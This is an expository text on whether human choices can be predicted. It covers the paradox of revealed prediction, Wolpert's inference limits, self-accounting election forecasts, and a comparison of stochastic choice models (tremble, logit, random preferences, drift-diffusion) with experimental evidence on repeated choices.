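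Rummens and Cuypers explained this by distinguishing external from embedded predictability. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both *P* and *A*. An observer outside the universe makes a separate prediction, *P*\*, and can set it equal to whatever *A* turns out to be. A predictor inside the universe can't do this, because his prediction is the physical event *P*, which the initial state has already fixed. For his prediction to be correct, *P* must equal *A*, which is an extra condition that the universe may not satisfy.

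Most predictions hardly affect the events they predict. Calculating Jupiter's orbit moves some electrons, which have a gravitational effect on Jupiter, but the effect is small enough for astronomers to ignore. The same is true of predicting a person's choice if she never learns of the prediction and nothing else the forecaster does affects what she chooses.

They also found a mistake in Scriven's conclusion that the available information could not imply what the woman would do. If the universe is deterministic, complete information does imply it, and an outside observer could draw the inference. Someone inside the universe, however, cannot both draw the inference and have the result come true. Lewis and Richardson's concession was already enough to refute embedded predictability, which requires a predictor who never fails. A given predictor falls short of this if there is even one person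 he cannot predict.

In the 1960s, the physicist and neuroscientist Donald MacKay had drawn the bolder conclusion that before a man decides, there is no prediction of his choice that everyone, including him, would be right to believe. MacKay called such a choice logically indeterminate. He supposed that the brain works like clockwork and that scientists can calculate what the man will choose. If the man came to believe their calculation, his brain would change, and the calculation would describe only his brain before the change.

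Rummens and Cuypers objected that this standard for truth is far too strict. MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the man heard and believed it. By that standard, "the window will still be in one piece tonight" is not true even if nobody touches the window, because it would have been false if someone had thrown a stone. A correct prediction in a sealed envelope is correct even if opening the envelope would have made it false.

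### Disagreement over determinism

Writers on the paradox draw opposite conclusions from it, partly because they mean different things by "determinism". Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, argues that the paradox refutes scientific determinism, meaning the doctrine that scientific methods could in principle calculate every event in advance. The engineer Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that it has no bearing on determinism.

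Syrakos makes the case with a short computer program that asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false" and then chooses the opposite. Anyone who reads the code can understand it completely, but the user still fails because he has to make two variables match in a program that sets them to different values. Syrakos compares this to being asked whether an empty square on a sheet of paper will still be empty in a few seconds, when you must answer "empty" by filling it in and "filled" by leaving it alone. You know what will happen, but the rules prevent you from giving the correct answer.

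According to Syrakos, the task is impossible because the laws allow no exceptions. If the program could occasionally deviate from its code, the user might succeed by luck.

That seems right about determinism in the usual sense, the claim that the past and the laws fix what happens. The paradox gives no reason to doubt that claim, since a fully deterministic device can produce the paradox. But Takács's target is also a real doctrine, and the revealed prediction refutes it if whoever makes the calculation must be inside the world and must disclose the result. Distinguishing the two senses resolves most of the dispute about determinism.

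Takács also claims that people cannot predict themselves. In Takács's example, a man called Peter has a computer that scans his brain, calculates what he will decide tomorrow, and shows him the answer. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation is out of date. If the computer allows for the change and shows him a new answer, reading that changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never get a prediction that accounts for the effect of reading it.

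The argument shows that reading the forecast changes Peter's brain, but not that it changes his decision. If he reads that he will order coffee, and he likes coffee and has no wish to defy the forecast, he will probably order coffee. A forecast of every detail of his brain would be harder to get right. Syrakos argues that a computer could not predict its own complete future state, even if it had no tendency to act against the prediction, because its memory would have to hold a description of all its future contents as well as the instructions for the calculation.

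Takács draws support from the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who argued that even a predictor outside the universe would fail if the person could run the predictor's calculation herself. Gijsbers compared this to the halting problem, for which Alan Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Syrakos replies that the halting problem concerns unlimited time, whereas anyone can find out what a program will have done after a trillion steps by running it for that long. An outside observer could likewise simulate the universe up to the moment of choice, and a person inside could not copy that simulation in time, because the simulation would include her copying it. Lewis and Richardson's point about who can finish the calculation applies here too, since only the outsider can.

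*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) gives a further reason why nobody inside the universe could be Laplace's demon. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, settles what happens next, because something not on the list might interfere. The prediction also requires that the list be complete, which a predictor cannot establish just by collecting more items. In relativity, some of what will influence a person may still be too far away for any predictor near her to know about, as with the star that catches Mary's eye.

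Syrakos objects that missing information cannot produce the paradox, since the user of his program has all the information and still fails. He is right, but Ismael's point is still a separate limit on prediction. It applies even to forecasts that the person doesn't see before choosing, although starlight would not affect most choices, so the unseen influence would have to be something more unusual.

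Ismael also explains why the prediction fails. When the past can affect the event only through the prediction, the predictor would first have to predict his own prediction. If a person answers the question of what she will decide by deciding, the same arrangement means that her answer cannot be wrong, though other people's answers can be. She may still fail to carry out the decision.

### Wolpert's theorem

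Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a limit on prediction that holds even when nobody tries to defy the prediction. It applies to any device, such as a computer or a scientist with her instruments, that can be set up in various ways and then gives a yes-or-no answer about the universe it belongs to. For every such device, there is at least one yes-or-no question that it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly, however it is set up.

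A question of the kind Ismael discusses shows why: "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If the device answers "yes", it is wrong, because its answer was not "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because its answer was "no".

Avoiding questions that are obviously about the device's own answer doesn't solve the problem, because such a question can be disguised. For example, we could take every state the universe could be in at noon with the device displaying "yes", and use the laws of physics to work out the set of states these would become by midnight. We could then ask the device at noon whether the universe at midnight will be outside that set. This question appears to be about midnight, but it has the same structure, so the device must get it wrong.

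The theorem makes no assumptions about chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light or computing power, and it would hold even if someone programmed the right answer into the device beforehand. It also covers instruments that observe the present or record the past, so no all-purpose, infallible memory is possible either.

The theorem is weaker in another respect. For each device, it guarantees only one question that the device cannot answer correctly, and Wolpert also proved that some possible device can answer any particular question correctly. The theorem gives no reason to think that the question a device gets wrong is what a woman will drink tomorrow. Wolpert says that it proves Laplace wrong "in a limited sense", and notes that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want answers to particular questions.

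### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Rummens and Cuypers expressed the general problem as an equation. If the act depends on the prediction by some rule *f*, so that *A* = *f*(*P*), a revealed prediction comes true only if *P* = *f*(*P*). Mathematicians call such a *P* a fixed point. Rummens and Cuypers thought that solutions would be exceptional. Their example was a fatalist who does whatever people predict, so every prediction about him comes true.

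A choice can depend on a prediction without making accurate prediction impossible. There are four rules for responding to a prediction of 0 or 1: obey it, defy it, always choose 0, or always choose 1. Every rule except defiance has a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is still correct after the person learns it. With more options, the share of rules without a fixed point rises but stays below 37%. People do not pick their rules at random, so these shares do not measure how often revealed predictions succeed.

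Forecasts about large groups have an even better chance of staying correct after they are published. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, both from 1954, independently showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for the reaction in the number he publishes. Many social scientists had thought that people's reactions were bound to make a public forecast wrong.

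Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote, and the candidate then gets 0.7 − 0.4*p*. Her share depends on the forecast because some of her supporters relax when she seems to be ahead, and others rally when she seems to be behind.

| Published forecast | Share she gets |
|---|---|
| 40% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 54% | 48.4% |
| 60% | 46% |

Suppose she would have got 54% if nobody had published a forecast. If a pollster truthfully reports 54%, her share falls to 48.4% and she narrowly loses. For his published forecast to match the result, it must satisfy *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. If he publishes 50%, she gets 50%.

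He could also find this number by trial and error. If he published 60%, then replaced each forecast with the result of a new poll taken after voters had seen it, his forecasts would run 60%, 46%, 51.6%, 49.4% and so on towards 50%. This works because a one-point change in the forecast moves her support by less than one point. If it moved her support by more than one point, each new forecast would be further from the accurate one, even though an accurate forecast existed.

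The argument holds for any formula in which the result changes smoothly with the forecast. If the pollster publishes 0%, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and if he publishes 100%, it cannot be higher. Some forecast in between must therefore equal the result it produces. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Scriven denied that the result covers all elections, because voters may react abruptly when a forecast passes 50% and the expected winner changes. Suppose a candidate gets 55% if the pollster predicts half the vote or less for her, and 45% if he predicts more. Every forecast is then wrong. If she loses only 3 points instead of 10 when the forecast passes 50%, she gets 52% after any forecast of victory, so a forecast of 52% is correct. This abrupt change therefore prevents a correct forecast only if it is large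 enough to change the winner.

Scriven added that the pollster succeeds because he knows how people would have voted without a forecast and how they respond to one, while the voters know neither. A contrary person with enough money could commission her own research to learn both and then foil the forecast. Her vote would make very little difference among a million others, so she would also need to influence other people.

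There may also be more than one fixed point. If depositors will withdraw their money when a respected forecaster says their bank will fail, and leave it there when he says the bank is safe, then either forecast would come true, and he cannot choose between them on accuracy alone.

### Forecasting a contrary person

A single person is the hardest case, because one vote cannot shift by a few percentage points. A contrary voter's response jumps from 0 to 1, so a yes-or-no prediction has no fixed point.

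Giving a probability sometimes helps the predictor. Scriven pointed out that a contrary person can falsify a forecast about her habits as easily as one about a single act. If the predictor says she will choose from a certain half of her options *r*% of the time, she can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. But this fails when *r* is 50, because the forecast then comes true. To defeat that forecast too, she has to change her behavior abruptly at some forecast probability. For example, she could always take A when the forecast gives it less than a 50% chance and always take B otherwise, which would make every possible forecast wrong.

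Juan Perdomo showed in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) that forecasters can always make their forecasts calibrated by choosing them partly at random, whatever effect the forecasts have on the outcome.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to tell the woman that her chance of taking A is 49.9% or 50.1%. She takes A on the mornings when he says 49.9%, and B on the others. Rounded to the nearest whole number, his forecast is 50% every day, and she takes A on about half the days. His forecasts are therefore calibrated for anyone who treats 49.9% and 50.1% as the same.

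The forecasts are also useless, because they do not distinguish the mornings when she takes A from those when she takes B. Perdomo found that calibrated forecasts of this kind may explain none of the variation in what happens. An onlooker who knew her rule and heard the decimal could predict her every time. In the sleep story, calibration could hide the fact that there was more to find out, but here the forecaster already knows everything there is to know and can still offer her only calibration.

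### How people respond to predictions

The contrary person in these arguments is an extreme case. Rummens and Cuypers cite the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance as evidence that contrary motives exist. According to Brehm, people who feel that their freedom to choose is threatened become motivated to reassert it. Rummens and Cuypers think most people defy a prediction only under certain conditions, such as when they discover that the predictor is trying to manipulate them. Someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour mend a shed tomorrow may see no reason to defy it.

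Some experiments have found that people's behaviour moves towards what was predicted. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), the psychologist Steven Sherman reported a study in which callers asked people to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 4% of those who received only this request agreed. Callers asked another group to predict how they would respond to such a request, and nearly half said they would agree. When a different caller later made the request, about 31% of that group did agree. Their predictions greatly overstated how willing they would otherwise have been, but making the predictions brought their behaviour much closer to what they had said. These people were predicting their own behaviour, however, and a person may feel bound by her own word in a way she would not by a stranger's forecast.

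*The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (Schultze-Kraft et al., 2016) tested how late people can cancel a movement when a computer predicts it and signals them to stop. Participants earned points by pressing a button at a moment of their choosing. The computer monitored their brains for the readiness potential, a signal that builds up in the last second or so before a spontaneous movement, and showed a stop signal when it detected one. Participants could still cancel the movement if the stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun, but not if it came later.

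The experiment shows that a person needs time to act on a revealed prediction. It does not show that people like to defy machines, because the participants had a reason to stop. Rummens and Cuypers had noted that a predictor could always be right by waiting until the person could no longer react, but they thought this would hardly count as prediction. For a button press, a person can no longer react from about a fifth of a second before the movement.

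## Models of choice with a random part, and how they differ

A forecaster who can offer only a probability still has to predict how it will change when the options do. If the woman with the two drinks has taken A on 80% of mornings, he may want to know what she will do when A improves or when the café adds a third drink. Economists and psychologists have built several stochastic models that fit the 80%. These models place the randomness in different parts of the choice process, so their other predictions often differ.

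### A fixed rate of slips

In the tremble model, the woman prefers A and usually takes it, but now and then she picks at random. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) credits the idea to Harless and Camerer, who used it in 1994. A random pick lands on every option with equal probability, including the one she prefers. If τ is the chance of a tremble and there are *n* options, then

P(A) = (1 − τ) + τ/*n*

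A tremble chance of 40% fits the woman's choices. She deliberately takes A on 60% of mornings and picks at random on the other 40%. Half of those random picks are also A, so she takes A on 80% of mornings in total.

The chance of a tremble stays the same whatever the options are worth. If the café replaced B with a drink she hates, the model would still predict that she drinks it one morning in five. A tremble is therefore a reasonable description of pressing the wrong button or misreading a question, but a poor one of hesitating between two things she likes.

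### The logit rule

People usually find it easier to pick the better option when it is much better. The logit rule allows for this:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β*d*))

Here *d* is A's advantage in utility, a number for how much she wants something, and β is her sensitivity to that advantage. If β is zero, she might as well toss a coin, and if β is very large, she almost always takes the better drink. With β = 1, the rule gives these figures:

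| A's advantage, *d* | Chance that she takes A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.693 | 67% |
| 1.386 | 80% |
| 2.773 | 94% |

Doubling A's advantage takes her from 80% to 94%, whereas the tremble model would leave her at 80%.

From a record of her choices between these two drinks, the forecaster can estimate only the product β*d*. A woman with β = 2 and *d* = 0.693 would also take A on 80% of mornings. The forecaster cannot tell from the record whether she likes A much more than the other drink and chooses carelessly, or likes it slightly more and chooses carefully.

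The logit rule is one of the Fechnerian models, named after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) defines these as models in which the chance of choosing A over B is *F*(*U*(A) − *U*(B)), where *U* is utility and *F* is any function that rises with the difference. The logit model uses the logistic curve for *F* and the probit model uses the cumulative normal curve, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

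The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the logit rule from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The rule goes wrong when two options are nearly the same. Suppose the café starts serving B in a red cup or a blue cup, and the woman does not care about the colour. She used to take A over B at odds of 4 to 1, so the rule now gives odds of 4 to 1 to 1 for A, red-cup B and blue-cup B. A's share falls from 80% to 67%, though a new cup for B is unlikely to make her choose A less often. The tremble model has a smaller error of the same kind. A's share falls to 73%, because a random pick now has two ways of landing on B.

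### Tastes that change

On the random-preference model, the woman makes no mistakes at all. She has several possible tastes, one of them is in force each morning, and she follows it exactly:

P(A) = Pr(*u*(A) > *u*(B))

In this model, the utility function *u* is itself random, and each morning she has an 80% chance of preferring A. Offering B in a second cup doesn't change how often she takes A. She still takes A when she prefers it, and otherwise takes B in one cup or the other.

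A lottery example shows how random preferences differ from the logit rule. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, contrast two ways of adding noise ε to the value of a ticket that pays *x* dollars with probability *p*. In the logit family, the ticket is worth *p* · *u*(*x*) + ε, so the noise applies to the ticket as a whole. With random preferences, it is worth *p* · (*u*(*x*) + ε), so the noise applies to how much the person likes the prize.

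Moving ε inside the bracket changes what the model predicts about dominated options. One option dominates another if it is better in some way and worse in none, such as the same ticket with a larger prize. Under the random-preference model, someone who always wants more money never takes the smaller prize, because none of her possible tastes favours it. Under the logit rule, she often takes it if the difference is small, for example 48% of the time when the larger prize is worth 0.1 more to her and β = 1.

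Predicting that someone will never choose an option is risky, because people sometimes press the wrong button. Sung and Wincelberg note that economists who use random preferences therefore often add a "tremble", a small probability that a person chooses by mistake.

### Noise during deliberation

The drift-diffusion model also describes how long a decision takes. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced it in 1978 to explain how people recognise things they have memorised. Applied to the drinks, it supposes that the woman collects evidence about which one she wants, and that each new piece is noisy. Her running total drifts towards A at an average speed *v*, which is higher the better A is, while noise of size *s* pushes it back and forth. She takes A when the total reaches +*a*, and B when it reaches −*a*. If she starts at zero, then

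P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²)

The upper line is the logit rule again, with 2*av*/*s*² in place of β*d*. Records of which drink she took therefore cannot separate the two models, but records of how long she took to choose might. If she needs one second on average when the drinks are equally good, she needs 0.87 seconds when A is good enough for her to take it 80% of the time, and 0.64 seconds when A's advantage doubles and she takes it 94% of the time.

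She can also go from choosing A 80% of the time to 94%, with the same drinks, by waiting for twice as much evidence before she decides, which takes almost three times as long. If someone hurries her and she settles for half the original amount of evidence, she decides in little more than a quarter of the original time and chooses A only 67% of the time. Her sensitivity β therefore depends partly on how long she gives herself to decide.

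A forecaster can learn from response times even when he has seen a person choose only once. If she took A after a long pause, the drinks were probably close in value to her and she may well take B tomorrow, but if she took A at once, she will probably take it again. In the basic model, her average response time is the same whichever drink she takes, so the time alone does not show which one she took. People's mistakes are often slower or faster than their correct answers, so later versions of the model let the drift or the starting point vary.

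### Mixing on purpose

A person may also prefer to vary what she does. The woman might get tired of A, or be unsure what she likes and want to spread the risk. One of Scriven's contrapredictive people might mix to avoid being predicted. On this account she chooses a probability *p* of taking A, and then acts on it. A simple version has her maximise

*p* · *d* + *H*(*p*)/β

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), a quantity that is largest at *p* = 0.5 and zero when she always takes the same drink. The *p*·*d* term favours A, and *H*(*p*)/β rewards variety. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β*d*, and solving for *p* gives the logit rule once more. Economists call models of this type additive perturbed utility, and Sung and Wincelberg use them to extend Fechnerian models to more than two options.

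So a woman with noisy judgement, a woman with noisy evidence and a woman who wants some variety could all leave the same record of choices. An experimenter could identify the third by offering a device that gives A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. She would accept the device, and might even pay for it, while a woman who prefers A and sometimes chooses B by mistake would rather have A for certain.

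Deliberate mixing need not look random either. Someone who wants B one morning in five can take it every fifth morning. Her choices on successive mornings then match 60% of the time, whereas independent choices at the same rate would match 68% of the time. Anyone who notices the pattern can predict her perfectly.

### One noisy person or many different ones

Most data on choice come from many people who each chose a few times, because researchers can rarely get one person to answer the same question often enough. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, warns that a pooled share is ambiguous. If 60% of choices go to A, everyone may be 60% likely to choose it, or 60% of people may always choose it while the rest never do. In the second case nobody chooses randomly, and a forecaster who knew which people always choose A would make no errors.

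The simplest remedy is to ask everybody twice. Suppose A's overall share is 80%. If 80% of people always choose A and the others always choose B, everyone gives the same answer both times. If each person is independently 80% likely to choose A, the two answers agree 68% of the time. In between, if *p* is each person's own chance of choosing A,

P(same answer twice) = 0.68 + 2 Var(*p*)

where Var(*p*), the variance, measures how much people differ in *p*. For example, suppose 60% of people always choose A and 40% toss a coin. A's share is again 80%, and the two answers agree 80% of the time. Someone who has chosen B once must be a coin-tosser, so the forecast for her next choice drops to 50%, while one choice of A raises it to 87.5%. All this assumes that people do not remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

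Fixed differences between people cannot explain all the variation in choices, because individuals also change their answers. Strzalecki (2025) writes in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that people reverse a substantial share of their choices, whether they choose again days or only minutes later. But differences between people can produce patterns that look like a quirk of individual psychology. In a snack experiment that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If one typical person following a logit rule had made these choices, the last figure would be above 84%, because KitKat would be further ahead of fruit snacks than of M&M's.

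One explanation is that people find chocolate and fruit hard to compare, and so choose between them more randomly. But a population with no randomness at all gives exactly the same figures:

| Share of people | Fixed ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

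Differences between people cannot explain some patterns of choice. Suppose 90% of choices favour A over B, 90% favour B over C, and only 60% favour A over C. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% of people would rank A above B and B above C, so at least 80% would choose A over C. Si proves that no mixture of people can produce this pattern, even if each person's choices are noisy, as long as the noise depends only on the options' values. In both of the data sets Si tested, however, differences between people were enough to explain the results.

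A person's other choices can also reveal stable differences between people. Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, used data from 1,000 American adults who completed 26 lists of choices about risk, delay, losses and sharing money. On each list, one option gradually improves, and the person's answer is the point where they switch to it. Aguiar hid one type of choice and had a pretrained Google model predict it from the same person's other choices. The average error in the predicted switching point was 17% smaller than if the model had given the typical person's answer. The gain vanished when Aguiar shuffled the other choices among participants, so it must have come from something stable about each individual. A forecaster who knew only the typical answer would have treated that part of the variation as noise.

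### The six models at 80%

The table sets each model to give 80% for A over B, and shows what it then predicts in three new situations.

| Model | Chance of A if its advantage doubles | Chance of A if B comes in two cups | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremble | 80% | 73% | 68% |
| Logit rule | 94% | 67% | 68% |
| Random preferences | depends on the spread of tastes | 80% | 68% if her taste is redrawn in between |
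| Drift-diffusion | 94%, and she decides faster | needs a version for three options | 68% |
| Deliberate mixing (the version above) | 94% | 67% | 68%, or less if she alternates |
| Fixed differences between people | depends on how many B-drinkers switch | 80% | 100% |

In a random preference model, it matters when the question is repeated. If the woman's taste depends on how she slept, she gives the same answer when asked twice on the same morning, while her answers on different mornings agree 68% of the time.

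Marketing researchers have found that adding a decoy can make people more likely to choose A. The decoy is usually an option that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Under the tremble, the logit rule and random preferences, a new drink can never make her more likely to take A unless it also changes what A and B are worth to her.

### Tests with dominated options

*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) compared the tremble, a Fechnerian model and random preferences in an experiment where people answered each question about lotteries twice. The tremble model generally did badly. The Fechnerian model predicted that people would choose dominated lotteries more often than they did, and random preferences could not explain the few times they did. Combining any of the three with expected utility theory, in which people weight the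 utility of each prize by its probability, left other regularities in the data unexplained.

An obvious fix is to add an occasional tremble to random preferences. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted various combinations to data from two samples of 46 people, each of whom had made 90 choices. The best-fitting model combined random preferences and a tremble with a theory in which people weight a prize partly by how it ranks among the others. This suggests that people's choices are random in more than one way, since most of the variation in these experiments looked like changing taste and a little looked like simple slips.

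Researchers can separate mistakes from truly odd preferences by asking people the same question more than once. If a person has a fixed preference and errs with probability *e*, two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Disagreement of 32% therefore points to an error rate of 20%, and a researcher can work out how many strange choices such errors alone would produce. In *Dominance and transitivity*, the psychologist Birnbaum had 220 people judge each problem four times and used a version of this model with two error rates for each problem. The data showed about 3% violations of transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

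### When noise looks like a preference

A researcher who picks the wrong noise model can mistake noise for a feature of people's preferences. The common ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox, is a long-running example. Suppose A is a sure $3,000 and B is an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both chances by four gives C, a 25% chance of $3,000, and D, a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, because dividing both expected utilities by four doesn't change which is larger. Yet many people choose A over B and D over C.

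But a logit chooser who obeys expected utility theory will seem to violate it. If she chooses A over B 80% of the time, A's expected utility is 1.386 higher than B's (with β = 1). C's advantage over D is a quarter of that, so she chooses C only 59% of the time. Random-preference and tremble models predict 80% for both choices. A drop from 80% to 59% is therefore evidence against the theory only if the researcher has ruled out logit noise.

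Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test that counts the effect only if she chooses A more than half the time and C less than half the time. Logit noise can move her choice rates towards 50% but not past it. In an earlier survey of 143 experiments, 78% had evidence consistent with the effect. Under the stricter test, 41% show it and 7% show the reverse. In newer experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, 10% show the effect and 10% show the reverse. The difference seems to be partly because earlier researchers mostly used lotteries likely to produce the effect.

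Even the stricter test can mislead if the researcher pools people who differ. Suppose 60% of a group choose A 94% of the time, and the other 40% prefer B so strongly that they almost never choose A. A's share is then 56%. If everyone follows a logit rule and the second group's preference for B is strong enough, C's share can fall to about 42%, even though each person obeys the theory. To avoid this error, a researcher would have to apply the test to each person separately.

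### Forecasts at higher stakes

Forecasts depend on the utility formula as well as the noise, particularly when the stakes differ from those observed. Sung and Wincelberg imagine two people, Anne and Bob, who choose between a sure $10 and an even chance of $4 or $16. Anne takes the sure $10 65% of the time and Bob 62%. An analyst fits both with a probit model and constant relative risk aversion, a standard utility formula, and estimates that Anne is more cautious and less noisy than Bob. When all the amounts triple, the fitted model predicts that Anne, though estimated to be more cautious, will take the safe option less often than Bob, 69% of the time compared with 74%.

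This happens because tripling the stakes multiplies Bob's utility differences by about 2.2 but Anne's by only about 1.25, so the influence of noise falls much more for Bob. Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals like this will occur somewhere with the two most common utility formulas, even if the analyst fits a separate Fechnerian noise curve to each person. They recommend other formulas that avoid the problem, and cite a 2017 experiment by Bruner in which more risk-averse people chose safer options more often.

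Keffert and Schweizer (2024) argued in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that some reversals are reasonable. Suppose a lottery has a second version that adds a little risk to its best prizes but keeps the same worst prize. An extremely cautious person, who looks almost only at the worst prize, will hardly care which version she gets, so noise may determine her choice. A moderately cautious person still cares about the good prizes and will choose the safer version more reliably. This reasoning supports the logit family for some pairs of lotteries, but not in the case of Anne and Bob, where the cautious person has a clear reason to prefer the sure sum.

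### Noise in choices and in valuations

Researchers can ask people how much a lottery is worth to them instead of asking them to choose. These stated values often seem to conflict with people's choices, with more people choosing the safer option than the values imply. Many psychologists have concluded that people have no stable preferences and make them up as they answer.

Different amounts of noise in choices and in stated values could produce the same conflict. Suppose a man can choose between a lottery that is really worth $16 to him and a sure $14. If his choices are noisy enough that he takes the lottery 80% of the time, and the noise in his stated values is normally distributed and half as large, he will value the lottery above $14 about 95% of the time. He seems to prefer the sure $14 20% of the time when he chooses and about 5% of the time when he states a value, though his preference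 has not changed.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* which combinations of choices and valuations are possible if people's preferences are stable. They compared these with the results of 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In about 70–80% of the experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing options, yet 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

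That is weaker support for stable preferences than it sounds, because even their strictest assumptions about noise allow half of all possible results. The newer experiments recorded both choices and valuations from the same people, which permits a sharper test. Assuming that noise and differences between people both follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 sets of data. People were more cautious when choosing than when stating values in about half the sets, and less cautious in the rest. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of normal distributions may be wrong. If it is right, a forecaster who learns what someone wants from her stated values will get some of her choices wrong for reasons other than noise.

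### Stochastic models without chance

A researcher can use any of these models without believing that people choose by chance. The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned the logit rule into a practical tool, explained its origin in Access Magazine without appealing to chance. In his account, people have different tastes, and the costs and other features of the options determine the tipping point at which people switch from one option to another. A choice probability is then the share of people on one side of that point, and each person's choice may be completely predictable to someone who knows that person's taste.

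The same holds for one person. If the woman's sleep determines which drink she takes, a forecaster who knows nothing about her nights can still fit a logit rule with β*d* = 1.386. Once he learns how she slept, no finite β is large enough to describe her choices, even though she has not become more sensitive to the difference between the drinks. The β he first fitted depended on his ignorance of her sleep as well as on her sensitivity.

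Some researchers think the randomness is real. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) treats choice itself as stochastic because of a fundamental randomness in the physiology of decision-making. That may be true, but the success of a logit rule is not evidence for the physiological claim.

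## Whether the unexplained part of choice is random

Decision noise is the part of people's choices that a given model leaves unexplained. Researchers have tested whether any of it is random by asking people the same question again, fitting far more flexible models, adding facts about each person to the models, and asking people to be as random as they can.

These tests can show that part of the noise is not chance, by finding what causes it, and they can rule out particular causes for the rest. They cannot prove that the rest is chance, because a deterministic process with a hidden state can produce the same data as a random one, as Werndl showed.

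### Asking the same question again

If a choice depends only on the person and the question, she will give the same answer every time. If her answers differ, something else affects them, which limits how accurately anyone who knows only her and the question can predict them. If two answers disagree 32% of the time and neither influences the other, the error rate is 20%, as the previous section explained, so such a predictor will be wrong at least 20% of the time. The limit does not apply to someone who also knows what changed between the two occasions, such as her mood.

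Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of lotteries, each with four equally likely payoffs. In one part of the experiment, the students answered ten questions three times each, with other questions in between and no warning that any would repeat. Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question.

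That figure pools ten questions, and nearly all the changes came from four "hard" ones in which neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these, students chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery paying 32, 45, 45 or 56. Between 39% and 51% of students changed their answer on each hard question, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six. If every student had an independent 80% chance of choosing a favourite each time, 48% would have changed at least once in three answers (3 × 0.8 × 0.2), so on hard questions the students were about as variable as the woman with the drinks.

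In a later part of the experiment, the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and the instructions told them so. Even so, 71% of them changed at least one answer. They had no reason to vary their answers to spread risk, because only one randomly drawn round counted towards their pay from these questions.

Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that most of this switching was deliberate. When a hard question came up three times in a row, the median student spent 7 seconds on it the first time and 2 seconds on each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. This looks more like carrying out a plan than thinking again. The students later explained their choices in writing. Of the 52 who had switched answers when a question was repeated in a row, and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 79% said they had switched on purpose, usually to spread their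 risk, and none called it a mistake. In the earlier part of the experiment, 29% of all the students had paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Half of 26 students changed their answer when the stakes were ten times higher. So did 34% of 47 students choosing between payments at different dates and 42% of 57 dividing money among three people.

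The conclusion assumes, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, that a person's tastes stay the same for the few seconds between repeats. If tastes changed with every answer, people could change their answers without meaning to. But the response times and the written explanations both make that less likely.

If the students varied their answers on purpose, the changes are weak evidence that their choices are random. If a student plans to take the risky lottery twice and the safe one once, anyone who knows the plan and has seen two risky choices can predict the third. A warning also spoils the repetition as a test of randomness, because a student's earlier answers become part of the situation she faces when she answers again.

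### Deliberate mixing or close calls

People also choose to randomise when a question isn't repeated. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a survey of this research, describes an experiment that let people set the probability of receiving each option. Offered a sure amount or an even chance of $20 or nothing, they wanted on average to randomise when the sure amount was between $5.30 and $12. Outside that range, a predictor could expect a firm choice. The survey also covers applicants to German universities who had to submit several rankings of their preferred universities at once, knowing that a random draw would decide which ranking counted. 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other, though they had no strategic reason to.

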